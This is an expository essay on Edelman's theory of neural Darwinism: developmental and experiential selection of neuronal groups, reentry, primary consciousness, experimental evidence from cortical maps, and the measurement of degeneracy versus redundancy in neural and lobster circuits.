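# Neuronal group selection and reentrant signaling as the basis of primary consciousness

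## The problem, the brain structures involved and the idea of selection

The theory of neuronal group selection, or neural Darwinism, is a general theory of brain function by the American biologist Gerald Edelman (1929–2014). Edelman proposed that a brain adapts to its surroundings roughly as a species does. Nerve cells form groups that vary from the start, and development and experience favor some groups over others. Signals running back and forth between brain regions then link the favored groups. Edelman called this two-way signaling reentry, and came to think that it also gives rise to basic conscious experience in people and many other animals.

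Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, a journal article that shares its title with his 1987 book, started from two observations. One is that individual brains vary. Members of a species share an overall layout, but their nervous systems differ in molecules, cells, wiring and activity far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine that had to work reliably. The psychologist Karl Lashley drew attention to this variation in 1947 but could not explain it. Despite this variation, each animal grows up to behave in the way typical of its species.

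The other observation is that the world a newborn animal meets, though it obeys the laws of physics, can be divided into objects and events in more than one way. Nothing in the stimuli marks the division that will matter to the animal, so it has to inherit or create criteria for dividing things up. Experience helps only so far, since even an adult animal still encounters new things.

Edelman set both observations against the view that the brain is a kind of computer, with more or less fixed wiring, that applies rules to signals with settled meanings. On that view, variation in the wiring looks like a fault, and it is unclear where the settled meanings come from. Edelman thought that facts of this kind presented the computer view with "insurmountable difficulties", which seems too strong. Any theory of the brain does have to explain how parts that vary produce dependable behavior and how the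 brain forms categories from unsorted stimuli, but the observations don't settle whether selection is the only way this can happen.

### Neurons, maps and a cup on a table

A neuron is a cell specialized for signaling. Its dendrites, which are branching fibers, receive signals from other neurons, and its axon, a single long fiber, sends signals on. When the neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels along the axon to a synapse, the junction with the next cell, where the neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters. Some neurons excite the cells they connect to, making them more likely to fire, while others inhibit them, making them less likely to fire.

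Synapses differ in strength, meaning how much the firing of one neuron affects the next. In *The theory of neural Darwinism*, one of a series of filmed recollections from 2005, Edelman compared the control of synaptic strength to a traffic cop on a highway, who can let cars through fast, slow them down or stop them. Experience changes these strengths throughout life, and Edelman considered the changes a necessary basis of memory and learning.

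Edelman estimated that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 30 billion neurons and a million billion connections, or some 30,000 connections per neuron. Genes ensure that a human embryo grows a human brain, but in Edelman's account the finer wiring soon comes to depend on which neurons happen to fire together, and that differs from one embryo to the next. He compared brains to faces, which follow a common plan but differ even between twins.

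*Reentry*, a 2013 review by Edelman and his long-time collaborator Joseph Gally, describes the cortex as a mosaic of areas. Neurons that respond to different features of the input gather in different areas, and long bundles of axons link the areas. Many of the areas are maps, which means their neurons lie in an order that follows a sensory surface or a feature of the stimulus. Touching two neighboring spots on the hand, for instance, excites neighboring neurons. No two individuals have quite the same maps, and a map's borders can shift within an animal's lifetime.

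The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain, not much bigger than the end of a thumb. It relays signals from every sense except smell to the cortex, and many fibers run back from the cortex to the thalamus. In *A theory of consciousness*, Edelman described the parts of the thalamus that handle vision, hearing and touch as each connecting with the cortex but not directly with each other. Another part surrounds them and can inhibit them, so that some become more active than others. The thalamus, the cortex and the connections running both ways between them make up the thalamocortical system, which has the main role in Edelman's theory of consciousness.

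Suppose someone sees a red cup on a table and reaches for it. Light from the cup falls on the retina, and signals pass through the thalamus to maps in the visual cortex. Color and form engage different specialized areas there, and if the cup starts to slide, its motion engages another. Other populations of neurons guide the arm. Edelman cites recordings from monkeys reaching for targets, which suggest that each reach came from the combined activity of many populations, each tuned to its own direction. The joints of the arm and hand also allow more freedom of movement than the task requires, so the fingers can reach the handle through many different movements. When they touch it, signals arrive in yet another map. By then the eyes have probably moved, shifting the image of the cup across the visual maps.

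A person looking at a cup sees one object that is red, round and within reach, yet no master area of the brain seems to collect the results from all the other areas and combine them, and none of the signals along the way is labeled "cup". Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain does this the binding problem. Edelman's answer was reentry.

### Two ways of fitting a system to its world

A system can come to fit its surroundings by instruction or by selection. In instruction, something outside the system imposes a form on it. In selection, the system already contains many variants that arose independently of what it would encounter, and encounters with the world multiply or strengthen the ones that happen to fit.

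Edelman took the distinction from immunology, where he had made his name. Immunologists had to explain how the body can make antibodies, the proteins that latch on to foreign molecules, against substances it has never encountered. Edelman recalled two rival answers in *Pauling's instructive theory vs Burnet's selectional theory*. The chemist Linus Pauling proposed instruction, in which the antibody folds around the invading molecule and keeps that shape. The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed selection. In his theory, known as clonal selection, the body keeps many cells, each with a different ready-made recognizer, and any cell whose recognizer sticks to the invader divides repeatedly. Pauling's theory was simpler and for a time more popular, but it turned out to be wrong.

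Edelman shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Rodney Porter for work on the structure of antibodies. In *The sciences of recognition and population thinking*, he credited Burnet and the immunologist Niels Jerne with the idea of selection, which then dominated his career. He also wrote there that a selective system needs a source of diversity, an encounter between the variants and an environment that arose independently of them, and a process that amplifies the variants that do well. In evolution, mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply the diversity, and the variants that do well leave more offspring, which amplifies them. In Edelman's theory of the brain, the variants are neuronal groups, local collectives of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. These groups leave no offspring, so changes in the strength of synapses have to amplify them instead.

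Edelman used "instruction" to mean more than teaching. The term covers any account in which signals bring a ready-made meaning into the brain, or in which the brain runs a program that has already been written. A child at school could still learn by selection if the teacher strengthens some of the responses that the child's brain could already produce.

Edelman (2004), in an interview also titled *Neural Darwinism*, pointed out that unforeseen variation counts as noise in a system that works by logic. A selective system uses that variation as its raw material, so the differences between brains, which looked like a problem for a theory of reliable behavior, become something the theory requires. The unlabeled world also becomes less of a difficulty, because no one has to supply the labels in advance. The animal acts, and the circuits behind the actions that turn out well gain strength.

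This reversal is attractive, but it proves little on its own. A brain that works by selection has to vary, but variation could also result from imprecise development, with a quite different mechanism compensating for it. Edelman's theory therefore needs evidence of selection as well as variation.

### Primary consciousness

Edelman first used selection and reentry to explain perception and behavior, and later extended them to experience. He meant first to explain what he called primary consciousness, which is awareness of a present scene without any concept of a self, a past or a future. In a *Discover* interview, *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), he defined it as "the experience of a unitary scene in a period of seconds, at most". For example, a person in a chair feels the seat, hears a voice and smells the air, all as parts of one scene. Edelman called such a scene the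 remembered present. In *A theory of consciousness*, he likened it to the beam of a flashlight in a dark room, which lights up only what it falls on.

Higher-order consciousness adds the awareness of being conscious and a self that can recount its past and plan its future. Edelman told Kruglinski that a kicked dog may bite or run away when it next meets the person who kicked it, but it lacks the language to plot revenge in the meantime.

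Edelman was a little imprecise about planning. In the same interview, he says that a lioness plans her jump at an antelope and that primary consciousness is an advantage because it allows an animal to plan. He then describes primary consciousness as free of "projected future plans". These remarks are probably compatible if the lioness's plan is limited to the scene in front of her. She can prepare to leap at prey she can see, but cannot decide to hunt somewhere else next week.

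The definition does not require speech, so animals can qualify, and Edelman had no doubt that dogs do. However, the best evidence, verbal reports of experience, is missing in most cases. Edelman therefore started from human beings, because people have similar nervous systems and can tell one another what they experience. For dogs, he had to argue from anatomy, sleep and behavior, and he admitted that this evidence was indirect.

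### From The Mindful Brain to Edelman's death

Edelman first wrote the theory down at Zurich airport while waiting for a flight. Kruglinski dates this to 1977; Edelman, in *Why I don't think the brain is a computer*, could no longer say whether it was 1976 or 1977. He presented it soon afterwards at a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, to which the biologist Frank Schmitt had invited about a hundred scientists. The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle then presented a separate theory that a brain function can be spread over many places. Schmitt combined the two papers into a book, *The Mindful Brain* (1978), without telling either man, and phoned Edelman to ask for a title only when it was ready for the publisher. According to Edelman, reviewers were delighted with Mountcastle's half and harshly criticized his, especially in England.

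Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1987) set out the theory of neuronal group selection at length. He had discussed consciousness only briefly in 1978, and he gave it a full theory in *The Remembered Present* (1989). The neuroscientists Horace Barlow and Dale Purves criticized the selection theory in 1988, and Francis Crick, who had turned to the brain after helping to discover the structure of DNA, mocked it in 1989 as "neural Edelmanism". Edelman replied that they had misunderstood what selection is.

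In the early 1990s Edelman worked with Giulio Tononi and others on computer simulations of reentry, and in 2000 he and Tononi published *A Universe of Consciousness*. Seth (2014), a former colleague, writes in the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist* that Edelman wanted to match features of experience with features of brain activity that would explain them, while others were content to find brain activity that occurs at the same time as the experience. Edelman and Gally published their review of reentry in 2013. Edelman died the following year in La Jolla, California, aged 84.

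### The positions and the disputes

Edelman holds one of three positions on how activity shapes a brain. The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux also believes in selection, but locates it in the synapses. He argues that the growing brain produces too many, and activity determines which remain. Constructivists hold that activity mainly directs the growth of new structure rather than pruning a surplus. If they are right, a good part of what Edelman and Changeux call selection may be closer to instruction. Researchers also disagree about whether any process in the brain should be called Darwinian, since neurons do not reproduce. Edelman's theory also requires "value systems", inherited structures that signal which events matter to the animal, and these look much like the reward signals from which computer programs learn by trial and error. The main dispute about consciousness is whether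 experience depends on reentry, which bears on how widely experience extends among animals. Edelman denied that the brain is a computer but expected scientists to build a conscious artifact one day, so we need to establish what he thought a program could not do. The last dispute is about artificial neural networks. Their training method, gradient descent, adjusts all the connections in small steps to reduce a measured error. This sounds like instruction, but something like selection among existing variants may also occur inside them.

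## Edelman's case: neuronal groups selected in development and by experience

In Edelman's theory, selection happens at two stages of an animal's life. As the brain grows, cells and their fibers form many slightly different circuits. Once most of the wiring is in place, experience strengthens some of these circuits and weakens others.

### How growth produces a primary repertoire

Young neurons have to move into position, attach to their neighbors and send out fibers. Edelman thought cell adhesion molecules, which he had studied himself, played a large part in this. These molecules sit on the surface of cells and make them stick to one another. Genes affect where and when cells make them, so each brain region ends up with its usual layout. But the amount a cell makes also depends on conditions around it and, later in development, on neural activity. Small differences in this amount change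 how far a cell moves and where its fibers branch.

Fibers also grow out and pull back, and in some regions many neurons die, partly at random. Edelman thought this made variety unavoidable in the finest branches. He called the varied neuronal groups in a region its primary repertoire. Many groups in a repertoire can respond to the same input, some better than others, a property he called degeneracy.

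Most of this explains where variety comes from, but selection requires more than variety. Cell death is probably the best reason for calling this stage selective. In *Brains, computation, and selection*, a mostly critical review of Edelman's 1987 book, Patton and Parisi (1989) mention his evidence that a young neuron's survival depends on making suitable connections and that nerve fibers compete for places on muscles. They are less convinced by his argument that differences between individual brains show that genes don't fully determine the wiring, since individuals also have different genes. Comparing genetically identical animals would avoid this problem. Patton and Parisi still accept his conclusion because other researchers had better evidence for it.

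### How experience produces a secondary repertoire

Experiential selection begins once most of the connections exist, and it changes their strength without altering the anatomy much. The circuits it favors make up the secondary repertoire and are more likely to respond to similar signals later. Edelman described the changes as happening in whole populations of synapses. He contrasted this with the artificial networks of the time, which he understood as storing information in individual connections.

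The 1987 book proposed two rules for these changes. Under one, a synapse changes on its receiving side when its activity closely coincides with activity at other synapses on the same cell. Under the other, the sending side changes according to its average strength over a longer period. Patton and Parisi could not work out from the book what drives the second rule from moment to moment. They pointed out that neither rule contains information about the task. A monkey's cortex would apply the same rules whether the monkey was learning to pick up seeds or to press a lever, so the rules don't instruct the brain in Edelman's sense.

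In 1990 Edelman, Gally and others suggested one way neighboring synapses could change together. Active synapses would produce nitric oxide, a gas that spreads quickly through nearby tissue and can briefly affect the strength of synapses there. Edelman reported that several laboratories soon found evidence for this. In his group's simulations, a signal of this kind led nearby neurons to form strongly interconnected groups.

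An example with invented numbers may make the two stages clearer. Suppose 1,200 young neurons settle in a patch of a monkey's touch cortex, and 200 die. The other 1,000 connect mainly with their neighbors and form five groups of 200. Fibers carrying signals from the index and middle fingers have branched unevenly across the patch, so group A gets 80 percent of its input from the index finger, B 65 percent, C 50 percent, D 35 percent and E 20 percent. The rest of each group's input comes from the middle finger. These five groups are the patch's primary repertoire.

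The monkey then learns to pick seeds out of a narrow hole with its index finger. When the finger touches a seed, A and B fire strongly, C fires a little and the others hardly fire. Each time the monkey gets the seed, the synapses that were active just beforehand become slightly stronger. After several hundred seeds, A and B respond twice as strongly as before and have gained 60 cells from the edge of C, leaving C with 140. The patch now has a secondary repertoire, and the next seed will probably activate A and B. If the monkey hurt its index finger and had to use the middle one, D and E could gain in the same way, but only because they already had fibers from the middle finger.

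### Why groups and not single neurons

Edelman allowed that a single neuron might occasionally be the unit of selection, but he gave several reasons for expecting it to be a group. Neurons in the cortex connect so densely with their neighbors that he found it hard to imagine one acting alone. In a group, if one cell dies or its synapses change in an unhelpful way, a few hundred others can carry on. Reentry would also be difficult without groups. Because fibers spread widely at their ends, a signal from one neuron could hardly reach one particular partner in another map and return, but it could reach a group.

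Critics found it hard to tell what a group was. At one point in the book, Edelman says that all the cells in a group have the same receptive field, meaning the area of skin or of the visual scene where a stimulus makes a cell respond. Barlow objected that there was no evidence of this in the visual cortex. When either Patton or Parisi asked Edelman, he replied that he had meant similar receptive fields. That claim is more plausible but much harder to refute unless someone says how similar the fields have to be. Patton and Parisi also repeated Barlow's question of what an animal gains when a set of cells that already does a job recruits more cells to do the same job.

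The definition matters because the existence of neuronal groups had been the theory's central prediction since 1978. Edelman wrote in 1993 that if a prediction this basic failed, "the theory should be discarded".

### The evidence Edelman offered

Some of Edelman's evidence came from anatomy. Parts of the cortex look like mosaics. The touch cortex of rodents, for example, contains clusters of cells called barrels, each of which serves one whisker.

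Edelman put more weight on experiments with adult monkeys. Michael Merzenich and colleagues (1983) cut a nerve in the hand and found that borders in the cortical touch map moved. The borders were sharp both before and after the change, no more than one or two cells wide, although the fibers bringing signals from the thalamus spread over much greater distances. Edelman argued that if experience selected neurons one at a time, cells serving different patches of skin should be intermixed at the border. A sharp border suggested to him that whole groups were competing for cells. Pearson, Finkel and Edelman (1987) built a computer simulation in which groups formed and competed, and it produced borders that stayed sharp as they moved.

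The simulation shows that competing groups could produce such borders, but other mechanisms might too. *A Neural Field Model of the Somatosensory Cortex*, a later paper, doesn't take groups as the basic unit. It proposes that changes in the connections from thalamus to cortex can explain both how touch maps form and how they reorganize.

Edelman cited recordings from the visual cortex of cats as direct evidence. In 1989, Gray and Singer reported in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* that neurons fired in a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in response to a suitable bar of light. The firing kept in step with the local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the activity of many cells around the electrode. This signal oscillated most strongly when the bar had the tilt and direction of movement to which the local cluster of cells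 responded best. Recordings from the thalamus showed no similar oscillations, so the rhythm probably arises in the cortex.

Gray and Singer's result is good evidence that neighboring cells act together, at least in cats looking at bars. However, it provides little evidence about selection, because cells that fire in step for a second can still gain or lose synaptic strength individually when the animal learns.

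### What moves the borders of a map

Later work has made the monkey maps harder to interpret. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out that researchers usually draw such maps by a winner-takes-all rule, which labels each spot with the finger that excites it most. A spot that responds slightly more to the index finger than to the middle finger gets the same label as one that responds only to the index finger, so a gradual change across the cortex can look like a sharp line on the map.

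Makin and Krakauer give an example from a human brain-scanning study in which an anesthetic blocked the nerve of the index finger. On the map, the neighboring fingers seemed to take over its territory. But the researchers got the same apparent takeover from scans made before the block by leaving the index finger out of the comparison. Makin and Krakauer think the all-or-nothing shifts of borders may be artifacts of this kind, though they don't think all changes in maps are. Edelman's argument for groups relied on sharp borders.

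They also reinterpreted the experiments on cutting the nerve that serves the palm side of the thumb and the next two fingers. After the cut, much of the nerve's territory in the cortex responded to the back of the hand, and most of this change appeared immediately. New fibers can't grow that fast, so the connections must have existed already, suppressed by other activity. The receptive fields were large and disorderly at first but became smaller and more orderly over the following weeks and months.

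Makin and Krakauer conclude that injury never gives a piece of cortex a really new function and only strengthens what was already there. This seems compatible with Edelman's theory and may even help it, since selection needs variants that exist before they become useful. But it doesn't help his case for neuronal groups, because single cells or synapses could supply the variants equally well.

Some of the change may start outside the cortex. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys*, a 2026 study of spinal cord injuries, found similar touch maps in the thalamus and the cortex of each injured animal. The cortex may therefore get much of its new map from the thalamus, although cortical mechanisms also seem to contribute. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, scanned 21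 people with surgically repaired hand nerves and 30 people without such injuries. The patients' finger maps had an unusual layout, most clearly around the middle finger. Weber and colleagues think the likely cause is that regrowing nerve fibers reach the wrong places in the hand and send scrambled signals, while the cortical circuits may stay much the same.

If active groups keep capturing cells from inactive ones, losing an arm should greatly change the cortex's map of the body. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before an arm amputation and again afterwards, with the last scan between six months and five years after the operation. The participants moved their fingers during the earlier scans and their phantom fingers during the later ones. The maps of the hand and the lips stayed largely stable. A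 program trained on the scans from before the amputation correctly identified which phantom finger was moving about 90 percent of the time for two participants, and 67 percent of the time for the one scanned after five years.

This doesn't fit well with a simple picture of competition, but I doubt that it refutes Edelman. The participants could still try to move the missing hand, which may have kept its part of the cortex active. Scanners also average over far too many neurons to show whether a few hundred of them now respond to a different body part. Direct recordings do suggest that other inputs don't automatically take over cortex that has lost its own. *Characterizing Evoked Movement Patterns and Connectivity in Sensorimotor Cortex After Sensory Loss* describes a squirrel monkey that had lost an estimated 98 percent of the sensory input from one hand. Eleven months later, only 20 of 69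 sites in the hand area responded to touch on the hand, and most of the others didn't respond to touch.

### Variation and selection during learning

Edelman's theory is about learning, so an experiment that trained rats tests it more directly than injury does. In *Response Variance in Functional Maps*, Takahashi, Yokota and Kanzaki (2013) trained rats to poke their noses into a hole when they heard a high tone. They recorded from the auditory cortex of eight untrained rats, eight rats after four days of training and eight after at least twenty days. At each site they measured how much information the firing carried about a tone's pitch.

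After four days, the sites differed from one another more than in untrained rats, and some had become unusually informative. After twenty days, fewer sites were unusually informative. The area that responded to tones also grew at first and then shrank. Takahashi and colleagues interpreted this as variation followed by selection. They also found that larger areas of the map contained more varied responses, which suggests an answer to Barlow's question. Recruiting more cells might give the animal more variants to choose from, rather than more copies of the same response.

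The pattern fits the theory, but each stage involved different rats, so nobody observed a particular circuit being selected or eliminated. The most informative sites also became rarer, which is a little odd, since one might expect selection to keep them. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the trained cortex had moved to a sparser code that uses less energy, which is possible. Because their electrodes picked up several cells at once, they could not tell whether the relevant unit was a single neuron or a small circuit.

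### Salt and pepper in rodents

The most direct challenge to the idea of neuronal groups comes from uninjured, untrained animals. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular tilt. The review *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* lists primates, carnivores, hoofed animals and tree shrews among the species in which cells with the same preferred tilt sit together in columns. Rodents have no such columns. Their cells that prefer quite different tilts lie side by side, as Ohki and colleagues described in 2005. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a salt-and-pepper map, the same phrase Edelman had used for what selection of single neurons would produce.

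The mixing isn't complete. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that nearby cells in mice have slightly more similar preferences than distant ones. Wang, LeMessurier and Feldman (2022), in *Tuning instability of non-columnar neurons in the salt-and-pepper whisker map*, found something similar for touch by recording 7,393 neurons in the upper cortical layers of ten mice while a device moved their whiskers. Each column in this part of the cortex corresponds to one whisker, yet only 52 percent of the responsive cells in a column preferred that whisker. Cells with similar preferences did cluster, but only within about 20 micrometers, which is enough room for a few neurons but not hundreds.

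Over 5 to 18 days, the preferences of between 35 and 46 percent of the cells also shifted significantly. Most of these cells had preferred a whisker other than their column's own. The mice had already mastered their task, so learning it didn't cause the shifts. The shifts could be seen as the continual variation that Edelman expected, but they also make a change in tuning poor evidence of selection unless researchers know how much tuning drifts anyway.

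Edelman could have replied that he defined groups by their connections and joint activity, so cells with different preferences might still belong to one group. He could also have pointed to the orderly layout of the barrels, which lie one layer below the cells that Wang and colleagues recorded. Both replies have some merit, but Edelman himself used the arrangement of receptive fields as evidence for groups in monkeys, so it would be inconsistent to ignore the same kind of evidence in mice. *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* adds a further difficulty. In standard models, excitation between close neighbors makes similar cells cluster, so the lack of orderly clusters in rodents suggests that this excitation is weak, whereas Edelman had thought cooperation between neighbors nearly inevitable.

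The prediction holds fairly well in cats and monkeys but poorly in the upper layers of rodent cortex, at least for groups of hundreds of similar cells. Mice can still see and feel, which suggests that a working sensory cortex doesn't need such groups.

### Groups defined by timing

Edelman's later work moved toward a different idea of a group. In 2004, Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman simulated a network of spiking neurons in which the strength of each connection depended on exactly when the neurons on either side of it fired. Strongly connected groups formed without being built in. But the simulated neurons had far fewer connections than real cortical neurons, and a timing-based rule is sensitive to how closely a cell's many inputs agree. A comparable simulation from 2005 produced widespread pruning of connections instead.

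Izhikevich (2006) found that such a network can contain far more groups than neurons, because one neuron can belong to many groups and fire at a different point in each group's pattern. This would give selection an enormous number of variants to work on. But Edelman had described the groups in monkey touch maps as separate at any one time, with sharp boundaries between them. If one cell can belong to hundreds of groups, whether a map has sharp borders or a salt-and-pepper pattern is no longer evidence for or against groups.

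### How to test whether groups are units of selection

To show that groups are units of selection, researchers would have to identify them before an animal learns anything and then follow the same cells through learning. Suppose a group of 200 cells helps the animal get food, but 20 of them hardly respond during the task. If the group is the unit, the synapses of those 20 cells should tend to strengthen along with the rest. If they stay the same or weaken while the synapses of the more active cells strengthen, then selection is acting on cells or synapses, and the group is just a set of cells that are close together.

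Researchers can run a stricter version of this test by giving neurons a light-sensitive protein and making chosen cells fire with a focused beam. They would compare a strongly interconnected group with an equal number of scattered cells from the same area, keeping the amount of firing and the reward the same. The comparison is needed because an animal's response to the firing of one set of cells would show only that those cells can affect behavior. Edelman's theory predicts that the interconnected group will strengthen as a whole, including members that the beam left out, and will respond more readily afterwards. His central prediction will have failed if the scattered cells strengthen just as much and the members that the beam left out do not strengthen at all.

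## Degeneracy and how it differs from redundancy

Degeneracy is Edelman's term for the overlap between neuronal groups that can respond to the same input. In a 2001 article, *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, he and Gally defined it as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job or produce the same output. They used "redundancy" for cases where identical elements do the same job.

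The difference matters when conditions change. Two identical electric pumps in a cellar are redundant. If one breaks, the other takes over, but a power cut stops both. An electric pump and a hand pump are degenerate. Both remove water, but a power cut stops only the electric one.

One of Edelman and Gally's examples was the genetic code. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids, and three-letter "codons" in RNA specify which one to add. Four letters give 64 codons, so most amino acids have several. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, give the example of serine, which UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify, so a mutation in the last letter does no harm. Even these codons are not perfectly interchangeable. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*,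 cite work on bacteria in which a change in the environment made equivalent codons differ in their effect on protein levels.

Antibodies are another example of degeneracy, since many different ones can bind to the same foreign molecule. Edelman and Gally also discussed gene knockouts, experiments in which biologists disable a gene and sometimes see no change in the organism. If the gene has a duplicate, redundancy explains this. But Kocaoglu and Alexander cite evidence that losing some genes without duplicates also has little or no effect, which suggests that different genes can compensate for the missing one. The gene may also matter only in conditions that nobody tested.

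### Why selection needs different circuits that overlap

If all five groups in the monkey touch cortex example had taken exactly half their input from each finger, practice with the index finger would have strengthened them all equally. The patch would have responded to the same touches as before, only more strongly. Identical groups protect against cell death, but selection can't favor one over another because they all respond in the same way.

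In a repertoire without any overlap, at most one group could respond to a given touch. Groups form before the animal knows what it will need, so learning would depend on such a group happening to exist and staying healthy.

Degeneracy makes it more likely that a brain built without foreknowledge contains a variant good enough for selection to start from. Selection could still work with only one suitable variant, if the animal happened to have it.

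### Measuring shared information

In 1999 Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put numbers on both properties. Their measures use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a neuron is active half the time, and a muscle contracts exactly when the neuron is active, the two share one bit. If the muscle ignores the neuron, they share none. In symbols, with H for uncertainty, X for a set of elements and O for the output:

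MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

Mutual information has no direction. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that a neuron and a movement can share information whether the neuron drives the movement, the movement sends signals back to the neuron, or something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues dealt with this by injecting random noise, uncorrelated across elements, into a subset of the elements and measuring how much of it reached the output, then repeating this for other subsets. Kocaoglu and Alexander note that in a system with no activity of its own, the mutual information is zero before the noise is injected, so any that appears afterwards must come from the perturbed elements.

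Redundancy is then the sum of what the single elements convey about the output, minus what the whole system conveys:

R = Σⱼ MI(Xⱼ; O) − MI(X; O)

Degeneracy compares subsets of every size k, from one element to all n. For each size, take the average information that subsets of that size carry about the output. Subtract the share they would carry if information grew in proportion to size, which is k/n of the total, and add up the differences:

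D = Σₖ [ average MI(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) MI(X; O) ]

*A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) gives an equivalent measure of degeneracy. It splits the system in two, adds the information in each part and subtracts the information in the whole. It then averages the result over all splits of a given size, sums the averages across sizes and halves the total. Degeneracy is high when either part alone provides much of the information that the whole provides.

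Three systems, each with four elements that are on half the time, illustrate this. The example leaves out the noise and takes the information as given. In the first system, all four elements copy the same bit, which is also the output. In the second, two elements copy one bit and two copy another, independent bit, and the output consists of both bits. In the third, the elements are four independent bits, and the output consists of all four.

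| System | Average information, 1 element | 2 elements | 3 elements | All 4 | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two copies each of two bits | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Four independent bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second system has six possible pairs of elements. Two of them are pairs of copies and carry one bit each, while the other four carry two bits each, so the average is 10/6, or about 1.67 bits. The proportional shares for one, two, three and four elements are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits. The averages exceed these shares by 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0 bits, which add up to about 1.67.

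The four exact copies in the first row are a standard example of redundancy, yet their degeneracy is 1.5, the highest value possible for four elements that together carry one bit about the output. The second system scores slightly higher only because it carries two bits; its degeneracy per bit is lower, about 0.83. The formula has no term for what the elements are made of or how they differ, so it measures functional overlap but not structural difference.

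Paclet and Duprat describe exact copies as having low degeneracy, but the formula doesn't give that result for these bits. Injecting separate noise into each element changes the result, because the elements no longer copy each other exactly. Tononi and colleagues found high redundancy and low degeneracy in a simulated network where every unit was connected to every other and all affected the output in the same way. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds that degeneracy in those simulations rose with complexity, which was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired alike. The measure can therefore separate degeneracy from redundancy in some networks, but only with the right kind of perturbation.

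The measures of redundancy and degeneracy can also be negative. Suppose the output is on only when exactly one of two independent elements is on. Neither element alone carries any information about the output, but together they determine it, so redundancy is −1 and degeneracy is −0.5. Paclet and Duprat therefore interpret the redundancy formula as overlap minus synergy, where synergy is the information available only when the elements are taken together. A redundancy of zero could mean that overlap and synergy cancel out.

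In Kocaoglu and Alexander's random networks of ten on-off units, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, apparently because isolated units stayed constant and this counted as robustness under the measure. Once they made every unit occasionally flip at random, cutting connections reduced degeneracy, as expected.

Network size is probably the most serious limit for Edelman's purposes. A network of 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰, and about as many ways to split it in two. Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that the standard calculation is infeasible even for moderately large networks. A neuronal group, the unit of selection in Edelman's theory, has hundreds to thousands of neurons, so nobody can carry out the full calculation on one. Tononi and colleagues proposed shortcuts, but Albert and colleagues thought their accuracy on large networks still needed checking.

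### Different circuits, the same rhythm

The best-known work on degeneracy in neural circuits concerns the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. A small cluster of neurons there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified computer model of the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly stop the receiving cell's activity. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

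About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, comparing 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the bursts and the gaps between them, with recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, between two of the neurons that follow the pacemaker, was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, as it is in the real animal.

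Many different combinations of neurons and synapses work in the model, but the details still matter. Almost 98 percent of the circuits failed, and circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms if their neurons differed.

One consequence is that a circuit built from the average values of several working circuits might not work. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, compares this to the square roots of 4, which are 2 and −2. Their average is 0, which is not a square root of 4.

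Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a good way to find out how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues called their model "semi-realistic" and accepted that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work in the presence of the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in a living animal. But there is also evidence of variation from earlier recordings, which found that electrical properties of the same identifiable neuron can differ severalfold from one animal to another.

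A larger difficulty for Edelman is that the result mainly concerns differences between animals. Each lobster has only one pyloric circuit, so variation among lobsters doesn't give any individual lobster alternative circuits to select from. Ozkirli and colleagues distinguish degeneracy within one individual from degeneracy across a population, and Edelman's theory requires the first kind.

Paclet and Duprat describe experiments by Powell and colleagues (2021) on a crab circuit that drives the gastric mill, a set of teeth in the stomach. The researchers could start the circuit's rhythm either by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, a small signaling molecule. The two rhythms were similar but involved different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, although it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron both times. A signal from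 a sensory nerve affected them similarly. The same pair of mechanisms can therefore look degenerate when tested with the hormone and redundant when tested with the nerve signal.

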